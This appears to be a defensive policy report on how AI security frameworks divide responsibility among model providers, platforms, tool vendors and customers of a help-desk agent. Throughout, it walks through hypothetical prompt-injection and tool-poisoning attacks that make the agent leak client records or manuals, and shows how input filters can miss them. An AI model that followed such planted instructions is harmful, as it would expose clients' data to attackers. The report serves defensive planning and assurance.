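| AIS-12 Source Code Management | Version control, code review and automated code analysis | CSP, MP, OSP, AP |
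| AIS-13 AI Sandboxing | Isolated environments for tools and plugins | CSP, MP, OSP, AP |
| STA-05 Control Ownership | A division of ownership for every AICM control | All five |
| STA-08 Supply Chain Inventory | A list of all supply-chain relationships | All five |
| STA-09 Service Bill of Material | A process for listing what the service consists of | All five |
| STA-10 Supply Chain Risk Management | Periodic review of suppliers' risks | All five |
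| STA-11 Primary Service and Contractual Agreement | Contract terms on matters such as security, changes and audits | All five |
| STA-12 Supply Chain Agreement Review | Review of agreements at least once a year | All five |

D should be able to learn what its agent contains from the STA-09 bill of materials, which lists the software, data sources, libraries, models and services in a system, with their versions and sources. Bregkou includes this control among the AI-specific ones that are in the AICM but not in AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants orchestrated service providers to monitor third-party tools in their workflows for vulnerabilities, so C has some responsibility for E's connector even though D chose it.

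But the guidance on STA-09 doesn't mention tool descriptions. D's list could contain "E ticket connector, version 2.3" and still be correct after the attack, because the code hadn't changed. D could fix this by adding a hash of the approved description to the entry, so that C could check the text from E's server against it.

The reviews can also come too late. D has to update its bill of materials and review its supply-chain agreements at least once a year, or after a significant change. A tool description that redirects the agent is clearly a significant change, but it will prompt a review only if someone notices it.

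STA-11 is the AICM's most direct way to put obligations on E. It requires service agreements to include a change management process, and the Cloud Security Alliance suggests rules on notice, approval, impact assessment and reversal. If D's contract treats a new tool description as a change to the service, E has to announce it in advance. An attacker who has stolen a developer's account probably won't send a notice, so C could block any change that arrives without one. D should cite this control by title as well as number, because the STA-11 guidance repeatedly labels its own terms as STA-10 requirements.

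Under STA-10's guidance, every party should also test contingency plans for integrity violations by third parties. To prepare for a successful attack, D could practise switching off E's connector and searching tickets by hand.

Of the technical controls, AIS-12 would help if E kept its descriptions with its code and had a second person review every change, but E isn't one of the roles the guidance addresses. Automated code analysis probably wouldn't flag an instruction written in ordinary English. Sandboxing under AIS-13 wouldn't stop the attack either, because the agent sends the manual to the connector, which never has to break into D's systems.

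AIS-11 is the most useful of the three because D could define a boundary around the manuals and C could block calls that send the manuals' text to another company. But the specification is only five words long and the guidance doesn't give this boundary as an example, so D would have to think of it.

### CoSAI on tool execution and plugins

The mismatch between CoSAI's persona descriptions and its component tables matters most for tools. The descriptions give the agentic platform primary responsibility for safe tool execution and the application developer a supporting role. The tables give the platform a minor role and make the developer accountable for plugins, data connections and integration security, with the end user or its organisation responsible for the work.

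The difference between accountability and responsibility doesn't fully explain this. It would allow D to be accountable while C did most of the work, but the tables assign the work to D's organisation as well.

The two accounts are compatible if they cover different activities. Tool execution would mean running a call, including isolating it, checking it against D's settings and stopping it if necessary. Plugins and integration would mean choosing a tool and connecting it with suitable access. CoSAI's other lists support this reading, since in them the customer of an agent platform selects the tools, and application developers set the access boundaries within a permission system that the agentic provider builds.

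On that reading, D chose the connector at step 1, and C ran the calls within D's settings at steps 4 and 5. The failure came at step 3, when nobody checked that the tool was still the one D had approved. That check could count as safe execution, which is C's job, or as integration security, which is D's.

CoSAI is clearer about the integrity of models. The company that serves a model should ensure the integrity of models and datasets when it loads them and while they run, and CoSAI lists cryptographic signatures among the model provider's responsibilities. It assigns no matching duty for tools, but C would be the natural choice because it loads the tools, just as B loads the model.

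CoSAI refers readers to its separate paper on MCP security for a fuller account of threats to tools, including tool poisoning, the theft of login credentials, and confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse its legitimate access. CoSAI advises companies to test the framework's assignments against those threats. This is good advice, but it leaves C and D to discover for themselves that neither is clearly responsible for checking for changed descriptions.

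If D had a reason to investigate afterwards, the framework would at least help. CoSAI wants agents' logs to include every tool call with its parameters, so the record of the printer search would contain the text of the manual.

### Does the tool vendor have a role?

None of the three frameworks gives an independent tool vendor its own role. The nearest match is CoSAI's data provider, whose duties concern the quality, source and privacy of data. CoSAI's list of evidence to request from vendors has no entry for tool vendors either.

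A vendor's role is easier to identify when the vendor also runs the platform. If C supplied the ticket connector from its own catalogue, C would have the duties of an agentic provider. E is independent, so the frameworks mostly apply to it indirectly, through its customers.

There is a good case for treating E simply as D's supplier. D chose E, can set conditions in a contract, and can move to another vendor. Companies already manage other software suppliers this way. Many connectors are free software maintained by volunteers, who are unlikely to read guidelines covering 247 controls. If D remains responsible for its choice, it has a reason to avoid poorly maintained tools.

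This arrangement works badly when D is small. E may refuse to change its standard terms, and D can't inspect code that runs on E's machines. Each of E's other customers has to repeat the same review with the same limited information.

The platform, C, could do more of this work because it sees the descriptions of all the tools its customers connect. It could notice a change once and hold it back for all of them. But C may never have chosen or tested E's connector. If C were responsible for everything the connector did, it might allow only a few tools, and D could lose one it needs.

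A separate role for vendors would assign some duties to the company that can change the tool. Only E can secure its developers' accounts, and one fix by E protects all its customers. The list of duties could be short: review and sign each release, number every version of a description, announce changes in advance, and offer accounts with narrow permissions. D could then ask every vendor the same questions. D and C would still need their own checks, because a volunteer might ignore the list and a dishonest vendor could give false answers.

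The best arrangement is probably to add a vendor role and make C compare descriptions by default. The vendor's duties would reduce the number of harmful changes. C's comparison would work even if E were dishonest, and D would decide whether to accept each change. If C passed on a new description without telling D, C would be accountable for the missed check. If C showed D the change and D approved it without reading it, D would be accountable for that decision. E would be accountable for the harmful description in both cases.

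## Do the roles match how agents are put together?

The five companies in the help-desk example have fairly separate jobs, so most of them are easy to give a role. But D could instead have bought the whole agent from one company, built it on free software, or discovered that an employee had already made one. Later, a user might add a tool, or the agent might start passing work to another company's agent.

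### What deployed agents look like

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Feature | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Platform for automating a company's workflows | 13 |
| Chat application with tools | 12 |
| Agent that operates a browser, computer or phone | 5 |
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Lets the user choose among different companies' models | 9 |
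| Publishes the source code of its framework or harness (the software around the model) | 7 |
| Supports Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents | 6 |

Nearly all of the 30 use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models, so most companies that sell agents depend on another company's. All of them have limited control over what happens when their agents use outside tools.

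The Index covers popular products that work with little setup. It leaves out companies' internal agents, specialist agents and frameworks for programmers, so it can't show how common each way of building an agent is. It also relies on public information, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

### One company supplies everything

Suppose D buys a finished help-desk assistant from A, which trained the model, runs it and built the application. In the AICM, A is the model provider, orchestrated service provider and application provider, and also the cloud service provider if it owns the machines. D is only the AI customer. In Microsoft's scheme this is SaaS, so A secures the platform and application layers, while D is responsible for usage and its own settings. In CoSAI's scheme, A has every persona involved in building and running the agent, and D has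 the governance and user personas.

The roles fit this arrangement well. In the attack on the dental practice's record, C had to mark the tickets as data and A had to train the model to respect the marks, so each could blame the other. Here A does both, so D has one company to call after a leak. Staufer and colleagues see a similar advantage in ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI can in principle coordinate safety from the model to the finished product. The developers of most chat agents can't do this because they build on another company's model.

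D does lose an independent check on the model when A supplies everything. A separate C that builds a platform on A's model has its own reasons to test the model and notice if a new version is worse. Without a separate C, D depends more on what A reports about itself. How much this matters depends on the supplier. In the Index, the most thorough safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But owning the model doesn't guarantee openness. Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, tied for last place, with public information on only one of the Index's eight safety topics.

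### D runs a free framework

Now suppose D downloads an open-source agent framework, runs it on its own machines and calls B for the model. Volunteers maintain the framework, and nobody sells it as a service, so no company is in C's position.

The volunteers wrote the orchestration software, but they offer no service and never run D's agent. D runs the agent, so under the AICM D should be the orchestrated service provider as well as the application provider and AI customer. Describing D's duties takes two columns of Microsoft's table. B's model service is PaaS, but D's duties for the application resemble those in the IaaS column because D also supplies the infrastructure.

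CoSAI, by contrast, includes providers of "software frameworks" in its agentic persona. This makes the volunteers responsible for the framework's security and sandboxing, and primarily responsible for safety controls around tool execution. They can write a sandbox but can't check that D has switched it on. Read literally, CoSAI's shared accountability at autonomy levels L4 and L5 would also make a volunteer who has never heard of D partly accountable for an agent that D lets reset passwords unsupervised. CoSAI recommends a contract clause for L5, but D has only an open-source licence, and such licences usually disclaim all warranties.

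D is better off in some ways than it would be on C's platform, because it can read the code, choose when to update and fix a flaw itself. But nobody has a duty to warn D about a flaw, and the volunteers couldn't write to their users as C could, because they don't know who runs their software. D therefore has to watch for new releases, and should give that job to a named person.

Seven agents in the Index have an open-source framework or harness, but several of them, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, come from large companies. A company like OpenAI can publish security notices and answer questions about its code, so the problem is probably worst for small volunteer projects.

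### An employee builds the agent

A low-code tool lets people build software by filling in forms and connecting boxes on a screen. Eight of the 13 workflow platforms in the Index offer a visual canvas for building agents this way.

Microsoft gives an example very close to D's in a security blog post on Copilot Studio. An employee on a support team builds a help-desk agent, uses an MCP tool to connect it to a company database, and decides that it doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft reports that such agents often go live without any alert to the security team.

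The post lists ten common misconfigurations, and the example agent has more than half of them:

- sharing the agent with the whole organisation or very large groups;
- letting people use it without logging in;
- sending web requests that bypass the platform's managed connectors;
- letting it e-mail data to outsiders, or to addresses the model chooses;
- leaving unused agents and connections in place;
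- running it with its author's access rights;
- writing passwords or keys into the agent itself;
- adding MCP tools that nobody maintains or reviews;
- giving the model no instructions about its purpose;
- keeping an agent whose owner has left.

Microsoft gives no figures for how often it finds each mistake, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how common the mistakes are.

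As written, the roles cover this agent. In the AICM, C is the orchestrated service provider, and D is both application provider and customer. In Microsoft's layers, C secures the platform, and D is responsible for usage and most of the application. In CoSAI's terms, C is the agentic provider, the employee does the application developer's work, and D's security team handles governance.

The gap is inside D. The employee who can change the agent has probably never heard of an application provider's duties, and the security team that knows those duties may not know the agent exists. CoSAI partly addresses this by making the organisation accountable for finding "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval. It also asks for criteria to decide when a tool that staff use has become an enterprise application. D would have to set those criteria itself, perhaps drawing the line when an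 agent gets a second user or access to clients' data.

Running the agent with its author's access rights also gives everyone who uses it the same access as the author. A new recruit could use it to look up records that only the author may open. If the author later moved to a more senior job, the agent could gain access to more records without anyone editing it. If the author left, D would still be the application provider, but nobody at D would be doing the provider's work.

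Microsoft says tools in Copilot Studio use the access rights of the person using the agent by default, and makers see a warning if they switch to their own. But Microsoft also says in the same post that author authentication is the default for certain tools, so D should check each tool rather than rely on the general default.

The platform also lets administrators require logins, restrict sharing, limit the use of makers' credentials and keep an inventory of agents. It makes more sense for D's administrators to set these rules once than for every employee to learn them. D's matrix should therefore split the frameworks' single role of application provider in two. The employee would be responsible for the agent's purpose, instructions and choice of data, and the administrators for access, sharing and ownership.

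Staufer and colleagues studied HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building agents, and describe the finished agent as a "joint product" of the platform and the business using it. Neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes. The documentation for seven of the 13 workflow platforms describes optional guardrails but no sandboxing, so an employee who skips the guardrails may have little other protection.

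### A user adds a connector

Suppose D's agent has been running for months when an employee connects it to her account at a note-taking service so it can save ticket summaries. Clients' details now go to a company that isn't in D's matrix.

The note-taking company has no AICM role, for the same reason that E has none. The application provider normally chooses an agent's tools, but here the choice was made by an employee of the AI customer, D. If D built the agent, it is both application provider and customer, and should deal with the connector. If D bought the agent from A, then a customer's employee has changed the provider's application.

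In that case, Microsoft's table makes the SaaS provider responsible for governing plugins and the customer responsible for which connectors are on. A would decide what kinds of connector its product accepts, and D would decide which of them its staff may use. Under CoSAI's split for plugins, D would do the work, and A would answer for a connection that it didn't choose and may be unable to inspect. CoSAI expects users to follow policies and report problems, but it doesn't list checking a tool before connecting it among their duties.

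This happens in real products. In a submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) says it keeps a directory of reviewed connectors, but users and companies can also add their own. It advises people to test any connector from outside the directory in a sandbox before using it with real data. That is sound advice for D's security team, but the employee is unlikely to have a sandbox or fake tickets to test with.

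She could also choose from many connectors. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counts more than 10,000 public MCP servers and notes that servers from companies and individuals may differ greatly in quality.

Once users can add connectors, two employees may have agents with different tools, so D can no longer review "the agent" as one system. A rule like the one that would have protected D's manuals works better here than reviewing each tool. If C blocks ticket text from going to any company D hasn't approved, the rule covers both the note-taking service and any service another employee connects later.

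### Another organisation's agent joins in

Suppose D's agent can't work out why the network rejects an employee's laptop, so it asks the laptop manufacturer's agent. That agent has its own model, orchestration layer and tools, none of which D can see.

Under the AICM, the manufacturer is the application provider for its own agent, and D becomes the manufacturer's AI customer, perhaps without signing an agreement about AI. Microsoft's table has only a customer and a provider, so D can fill in one table with C and the manufacturer another with its own platform, but neither table covers the exchange between the agents.

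CoSAI gives each organisation its own set of personas. When several agents share a platform, the platform supplies the communication protocols, and responsibility for coordination is shared. If two agents run on different platforms, there are two agentic providers, and CoSAI doesn't specify which is accountable for the connection. It says that AI systems spanning organisations need "enhanced coordination mechanisms" but doesn't describe any.

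Suppose an injected instruction in a ticket tells D's agent to ask the manufacturer to unlock a particular laptop, which is stolen. The manufacturer's agent receives a properly formatted request from D's agent and has no way to tell whether an employee wanted the laptop unlocked or a stranger wrote the instruction in a ticket.

Several organisations have raised this problem with the US government without claiming to have solved it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asks how a service at the end of such a chain can verify that an accountable human stands at the start. Anthropic asks which permissions an agent inherits when another agent gives it a task, and whether it should pass the first agent's credentials to a third. It also warns that an agent is likely to trust text from another agent more than the output of an ordinary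 tool, so an injected instruction could become more trusted as it passes between agents. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finds significant gaps in guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely.

D can manage its own side by treating the manufacturer's agent as a tool, limiting what its own agent sends and treating the replies as untrusted text. The manufacturer can refuse to unlock laptops without a phone call. But no framework role or layer makes anyone responsible for passing between the organisations proof of who made the request. D would have to supply the proof and the manufacturer would have to check it, so they need a common format.

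This arrangement is probably still rarer than the use of outside tools. Only six agents in the Index support A2A, while 20 support MCP, and all six are enterprise platforms. These figures measure what the products can do rather than how often companies use them this way.

### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | AICM roles | Microsoft's layers | CoSAI's personas | Where duties go astray |
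|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplies everything | A: model, orchestrated service and application provider, perhaps cloud provider. D: customer | A: platform, application. D: usage, settings | A: all personas for building and running the agent. D: governance, users | Few gaps, but D depends on A's own reports |
| D runs a free framework | A: model provider. B: cloud provider, perhaps orchestrated service provider. D: all other roles. Volunteers: none | B: platform. D: application, usage | A: model provider. B: serving, platform. Volunteers: agentic provider. D: developer, governance, users | Nobody has to warn D of flaws. Volunteers share accountability at L4 and L5 for an agent they can't see |
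| An employee uses a low-code tool | C: orchestrated service provider. D: application provider, customer | C: platform. D: most of the application, usage | C: agentic provider. Employee: developer, user. D's security team: governance | The security team answers for agents it may not know about. Nobody does the work after the employee leaves |
| A user adds a connector | A or D, whoever built the agent: application provider. D: customer. New vendor: none | Builder: application. D: usage, choice of connectors | Builder: developer. Employee: user. New vendor: data provider at most | Builder and D both have duties. An outside builder may be unable to see the connector |
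| Another organisation's agent joins in | A full set of roles on each side. D is also the other organisation's customer | Two separate tables | A full set on each side | Nobody has to prove who made the request |

For simplicity, the table omits A and B where their jobs don't change.

### Anthropic's four parts

Anthropic divides an agent by its parts rather than by the companies involved. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. Anthropic's submission to NIST a month earlier uses the same four terms, but two of them have different meanings there.

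| Part | *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April) | Submission to NIST (March) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model that reasons and plans | The model and its capabilities |
| Harness | The model's instructions and guardrails | The software that manages prompts, formats tool calls and keeps the agent running |
| Tools | Services and applications the model can use | The tools it can call |
| Environment | The product in which the agent runs, and the files and systems it can reach | The limits on what it can affect, such as a sandbox or network restrictions |

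Who is responsible for the harness depends on which of the two meanings of "harness" is used. At the help desk, C runs the software and D writes the instructions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term to cover both software and operational configuration, which would make C and D jointly responsible for the harness. A contract that made one party responsible for "the harness" would therefore need to define the word.

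Neither Anthropic document assigns each part to an owner. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, claims that Anthropic makes the model provider responsible for the model and the deploying organisation responsible for the other three parts. Pik's company sells security products for those three parts, and he added the ownership table in his article himself. In its submission, Anthropic expects model developers to make models more robust and deployers to use measures such as sandboxing and limited permissions. But it also describes harness and product controls that it builds itself, which Pik would leave to the deploying organisation. Anthropic concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

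So the four parts can't replace a responsibility matrix, but they could make good rows for one. For each part, D could ask who can change it, who can see it and who can limit it, without first deciding which company counts as an orchestrated service provider. This would have helped with the free framework, where volunteers write part of the harness and D runs it.

The environment is the most useful of the four because it gives network and file restrictions their own row. Anthropic argues that the harness and environment largely determine the damage after a model follows injected instructions. The same mistake does much less damage in a tight sandbox than on a machine full of passwords. D could assign that row to whoever runs the sandbox, whose duty would stay the same if somebody changed the model or added a tool.

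The division doesn't work well when agents from two organisations interact. From D's side, the manufacturer's agent could count as a tool or as part of the environment, but it also has four parts of its own. Anthropic describes permissions between such agents as an open problem.

### Can a role keep up with the agent?

The frameworks have a reasonable defence against much of this, because their roles describe functions and one company can have several. CoSAI states that the persona for an activity may vary between systems. A company that supplies everything, or runs its own framework, takes on more roles. Microsoft's rule that security duties rest with whoever performs the task is even more flexible. When an employee adds a connector, she performs the task of choosing a tool, so the duty falls on her side at that moment, whatever the parties assumed in the original contract.

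The objection is that a company usually decides who owns what when it buys or builds the agent, but the agent keeps changing. Available studies support at least part of this. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,060 servers and found that 40.9% had been updated in the previous 90 days. The opposite problem is that nobody may be fixing flaws in the 21.9% of servers that had been inactive for more than a year.

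Those figures don't show how many updates changed what a tool does or how many agents received the updates automatically. Many of the updates were probably harmless. *MCP-Eco* (2026) gathers 9,200 declarations of MCP servers from software projects, but leaves it to later research to count how many fix a version and how many use remote servers. The difference is important for D because a local copy stays on the version D inspected, while E can change a remote connector at any time.

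Changes can also come from the service behind a connector. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on an existing web interface to the underlying service. If D's connector works this way, the company that makes the ticketing system could alter what the agent receives without E or D changing anything.

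An agent can gain access to more information even if its tools don't change. In its documentation for Agent 365, a product for managing agents, Microsoft describes agents that have their own user accounts. Colleagues can share files with such an agent as they would with a person, so its access grows over time. The agent might later use one employee's file to answer a question from another who isn't allowed to see it. Microsoft supplies identity controls, policies and monitoring, but doesn't control the internal behaviour of other companies' agents. D could assign every role correctly on the first day and still not notice that the agent had gained access to more information than any employee.

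Both sides are partly right. Flexible roles work for an agent that one company supplies, and they mostly work for a free framework. They don't help when nobody performs the task, as with an agent whose author has left. They also help little when a person takes on a role without knowing it. Under Microsoft's rule, an employee who connects a note-taking service may become responsible for vetting it, but she won't vet it unless she is stopped and told to.

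The fix is to make the change of role something the software can detect. C could keep every new connector switched off until someone D has authorised accepts responsibility for it. Copilot Studio already has a version of this, since it brings in MCP servers as connectors that need the IT department's approval. The check should be in C's software rather than left to the model, because an injected instruction could make the model skip it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* gives this reason in its advice on human review.

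Such a check would slow people down, and if approval took three weeks, some employees would paste tickets into an unapproved chatbot instead. D could reduce the delay by approving some kinds of connector in advance, such as those that only read public information. A person would still have to approve connectors that receive clients' data, and D would record that person's name next to the tool.

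## What does a completed matrix prove?

Suppose every row of D's matrix has a name in it. C has agreed to hold back new connectors, A has agreed to train its model to resist injected instructions, and E has agreed to announce changes to its tool descriptions. D's managers want to know whether they can switch the agent on.

The matrix shows only that each duty has an owner. C may have accepted the duty to hold back connectors without ever writing the code. Even if C's code works, the agent could still leak a client's record, because that attack arrived in a ticket. D therefore needs separate evidence that each duty has an owner, that the owner has carried it out, and that the agent won't leak client records.

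| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Example at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| The duty has an owner | A matrix or contract that both sides have accepted | C's signature next to "hold back new connectors" |
| The owner has carried it out | Settings, logs, test results, an independent auditor's report | A record of C blocking an altered connector |
| The assembled agent is acceptably safe | Attacks on the whole agent, with D's own tools and settings | The number of planted tickets that get a client's record out |

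D also has to decide what "acceptably" means, preferably before seeing the results. A failure rate tolerable for searching manuals might be far too high for resetting passwords.

### A supplier's own answers

The AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on the AICM, is often the easiest evidence for D to get. The version for AICM 1.1 has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review, so some of the 247 controls have more than one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), an entry for a set of insurance software tools, describes the questionnaire as yes/no questions that a customer or auditor may want to ask a provider.

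To complete the questionnaire, C would decide which of its services the answers cover, work out which controls apply to its role, and answer the questions about them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains which columns to complete and gives rules on ownership, evidence and documentation. C would then submit the questionnaire to the STAR Registry, the Alliance's public list of assessed companies. According to the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, the registry publishes the documents a company submits, along with the company's level and badges.

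This gives C a Level 1 entry in STAR for AI, the part of the programme that covers AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that Level 1 involves no third-party audit, but it calls the result a "Level 1 certification", which a buyer could easily mistake for an independent check.

A Level 1 entry is a supplier's public claim about its own work, and it can be true but misleading. For example, C can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it filters input for attacks if it filters what employees type, even if tickets from E's connector bypass the filter. D would have to read C's explanation closely to notice this, and might need to ask C directly.

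D still benefits from the entry. According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), the registry spares buyers and vendors a separate questionnaire for every sale. Once C has published one set of answers, it also can't easily give different answers to different customers.

D should check which version of the questionnaire an entry uses. The AI Hub entry uses version 1.0.2, which belongs to the earlier matrix, and some controls have changed numbers since then.

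### A grade for the answers

Self-assessments in the cloud part of the registry have varied in quality, and buyers have often had to interpret them, according to Campus Technology's *New Cloud Security Auditing Tool Utilizes AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). The Alliance responded with Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses AI to grade a company's answers. A company that passes gets a badge on its entry.

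According to SecurityBrief UK, the cloud version of the service scores each question and each subject area, and sends the report privately to the company. The company can then revise its answers and resubmit them, up to ten times if it isn't a member of the Alliance. The AI version probably works in much the same way.

The grade should make vague answers less common. But the service grades C's description of its filter, so C could improve its score by rewriting the description without changing the filter. Unless C shares the report, D sees only the badge and may not learn which answers were weak.

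### How many AI services are in the registry?

Security Boulevard reported in May 2026 that the registry held more than 3,400 assessments. That figure includes cloud services, which have had entries for years, so it is weak evidence about AI. Security Boulevard names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk among the early AI entrants.

Few companies reached the higher level at first. Andesite (2026), which sells AI software to security teams, claimed in January to be the third company in the world to reach Level 2 for AI. The level had opened about two months earlier, and more companies have presumably reached it since.

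Security Boulevard also reported that companies selling security products for agents, such as MCP gateways, were missing from the AI entries. If C or E has no entry either, D can send that vendor the AI-CAIQ directly, since the Cloud Security Alliance also intends the questionnaire for evaluating vendors.

### What Level 2 adds

Level 2 requires an independent firm to assess the company. In November, *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) reported three routes to certification and a separate route to an attestation, which is an auditor's formal opinion.

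| Route | What it builds on |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and the AICM | A certificate for managing information security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the AICM | A certificate for managing AI |
| Both ISO standards and the AICM | Both certificates; the broadest route |
| SOC 2 and the AICM | An auditor's report on the design of controls and whether they operated effectively |

Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted. For the certification routes, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the result, which makes it harder for a company to claim a certificate it doesn't hold.

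An older Level 2 entry may be weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* says the first version, from November 2025, was built on ISO/IEC 42001. Security Boulevard says that version combined the ISO certificate with automated scoring. If so, people audited the company's management of AI, but only software assessed its answers about the AICM's controls. For the current ISO/IEC 42001 route, the Cloud Security Alliance says the additional controls are "implemented and assessed". D should therefore ask a supplier for the date and route as well as the level.

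An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that C has an organised way of finding and handling AI risks. C could have one and still run a poor filter, if it had recorded the risk and accepted it. The SOC 2 route gives D better evidence that C has done its work, because the auditor has to examine whether the controls operated. For instance, the auditor could pick ten connectors that changed during the year and check whether C held each one back. But the auditor examines only C's service, so D couldn't learn from the report how that service behaves with A's model and D's tickets.

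### What the auditor checks

The table shows some of the checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which apply to B.

| Control | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| A&A-01 Audit policies | Whether the policies are adequate, guarantee auditors' independence and get a yearly review |
| A&A-06 Remediation | Whether the company followed up a sample of its planned corrections |
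| AIS-04 Secure development | Written procedures, then samples of threat models, code, scan reports and repair records |
| AIS-05 Security testing | Policies on testing, and the criteria for accepting new systems |
| AIS-09 Input validation | Whether filters are active for users and for other software, and whether the company regularly attacks them in tests |
| AIS-10 Output validation | Whether tests cover unsafe content, data leaks through links, and outputs that trigger unsafe actions |

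An auditor who reads a policy learns only that B has a rule. The samples for A&A-06 and AIS-04 are better evidence because they show whether B followed it. Under AIS-04, if B does no regular security testing, the auditor assesses its reasons and whatever safeguards it uses instead, so two companies with the same result may have done quite different things.

AIS-09 matters most for the planted ticket. The auditor should check that B's tests include manipulative wording, several languages and attacks hidden in images, and that B makes improvements based on the findings. B should also measure how well its filter works, for example by tracking the percentage of attacks it detects.

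That measure can mislead because, in ordinary use, B's filter counts only the attacks it catches. If attackers find wording that gets past the filter, detections may fall, which could look like a drop in attacks. B can measure what the filter misses only by testing it with prepared attacks. The guidelines require such tests but set no maximum failure rate, so B could pass with a filter that misses one attack in ten.

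The checks for AIS-10 cover outputs that lead an agent to act unsafely, such as the tool call that posted the dental practice's record. The implementation examples for application providers omit these outputs. But B's tests wouldn't use D's ticketing system, so a call that is harmless in B's test could leak a record at D.

D should also ask who carried out an audit. The October 2025 edition of the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines is for internal as well as external auditors, so when a supplier says it has been audited against the AICM, its own staff may have done the audit.

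### CoSAI's evidence requirements

CoSAI wants verifiable evidence for every responsibility its framework assigns. It summarises the evidence by layer and leaves the details to a separate workbook.

| Layer | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | AI policy, list of risks, training records, audit reports |
| AI Information | Privacy assessments, descriptions of datasets, records of where data came from, consent records |
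| AI Application | Design documents, safety tests, results of override tests, agents' logs |
| AI Platform | SOC 2 reports, guardrail settings, a register of models |
| AI Model Provider | Model documentation, training data documents, reports of simulated attacks, records that verify how software was built |

An AI policy or design document shows what a company intends to do, while an override test result shows whether somebody could stop the agent. D should weigh the two very differently, even though CoSAI lists them side by side.

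The requirements also increase with the agent's autonomy level.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| L0–L1 | The minimum for each vendor, a record of which tools the agent may use, and ordinary application logs |
| L2–L3 | Also evidence that approval steps or guardrails work, logs of attempts to cross boundaries, and override tests every quarter |
| L4–L5 | Also permission lists with regular reviews, full action logs, tests of every escalation procedure, and stop-switch tests monthly or after each deployment |
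| L5 only | Also continuous monitoring, and simulated attacks on the agent's decision boundaries at least every quarter |

D has to test the stop switch much more often at L4 than at L2, so it has a reason to think before it relaxes supervision.

But CoSAI explicitly requires regular simulated attacks on a deployed agent only at L5. The attack on the dental practice would also work on a less independent agent that could read tickets and post replies without approval, so D shouldn't wait until L5 to test for it.

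The minimum evidence for vendors is even thinner. From an agentic provider such as C, CoSAI asks for documents on the agent's behaviour and the override mechanism, plus a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how controls operated over a period. The minimum doesn't include results from testing the override mechanism. D should ask for those too, because a well-documented mechanism can still fail.

### When good figures make a poor agent

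Even test results from every supplier may not show whether the assembled agent is safe. Suppose the help desk has three defences against a planted ticket, and an attack succeeds only if all three fail. A's model follows the planted instruction in 1% of attacks, B's filter misses 10%, and C's permission check misses 20%. These figures are invented, and the 1% is optimistic given the measured results for prompt injection.

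In a hypothetical set of 100,000 different attacks, the model fails on 1,000. If the failures are independent, an attack that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the filter or the permission check. In that case, the filter misses 100 of the 1,000 and the permission check misses 20 of those 100, so 20 of the 100,000 attacks succeed, or 0.02%.

A low success rate per attempt can still be unsafe because an attacker can send many tickets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.02% and 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 18%.

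Now suppose that every attack that beats the model also beats the filter. The filter still misses 10,000 of the 100,000 attacks, but those include all 1,000 that the model follows, so the filter stops none of them. The permission check misses 200 of the 1,000, so the success rate is 0.2%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises to about 86%.

| How the failures overlap | Successes in 100,000 attacks | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
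|---|---|---|
| The filter catches every attack that beats the model | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 20 | 18% |
| Every attack that beats the model also beats the filter | 200 | 86% |
| Every attack that beats the model also beats the filter and the permission check | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

A, B and C would report the same figures in all four cases. Even if an honest auditor confirmed each figure separately, D wouldn't know whether a leak was unlikely or almost certain.

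The model and the filter could plausibly miss some of the same attacks, because both may have learned to detect text that sounds like an attack. A permission check that follows a fixed rule doesn't depend on the wording, so it is less likely to fail in the same cases.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier ones. A real attacker may do better by learning from failures, or worse by resending much the same ticket.

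### Who runs the combined test?

Testing the whole agent naturally falls to D, because it chose the tools, permissions and data. D could set up a copy of the help desk with invented clients, plant tickets, and count how many records get out. But it would need permission from B, C and E to attack their services, and might need their technical help.

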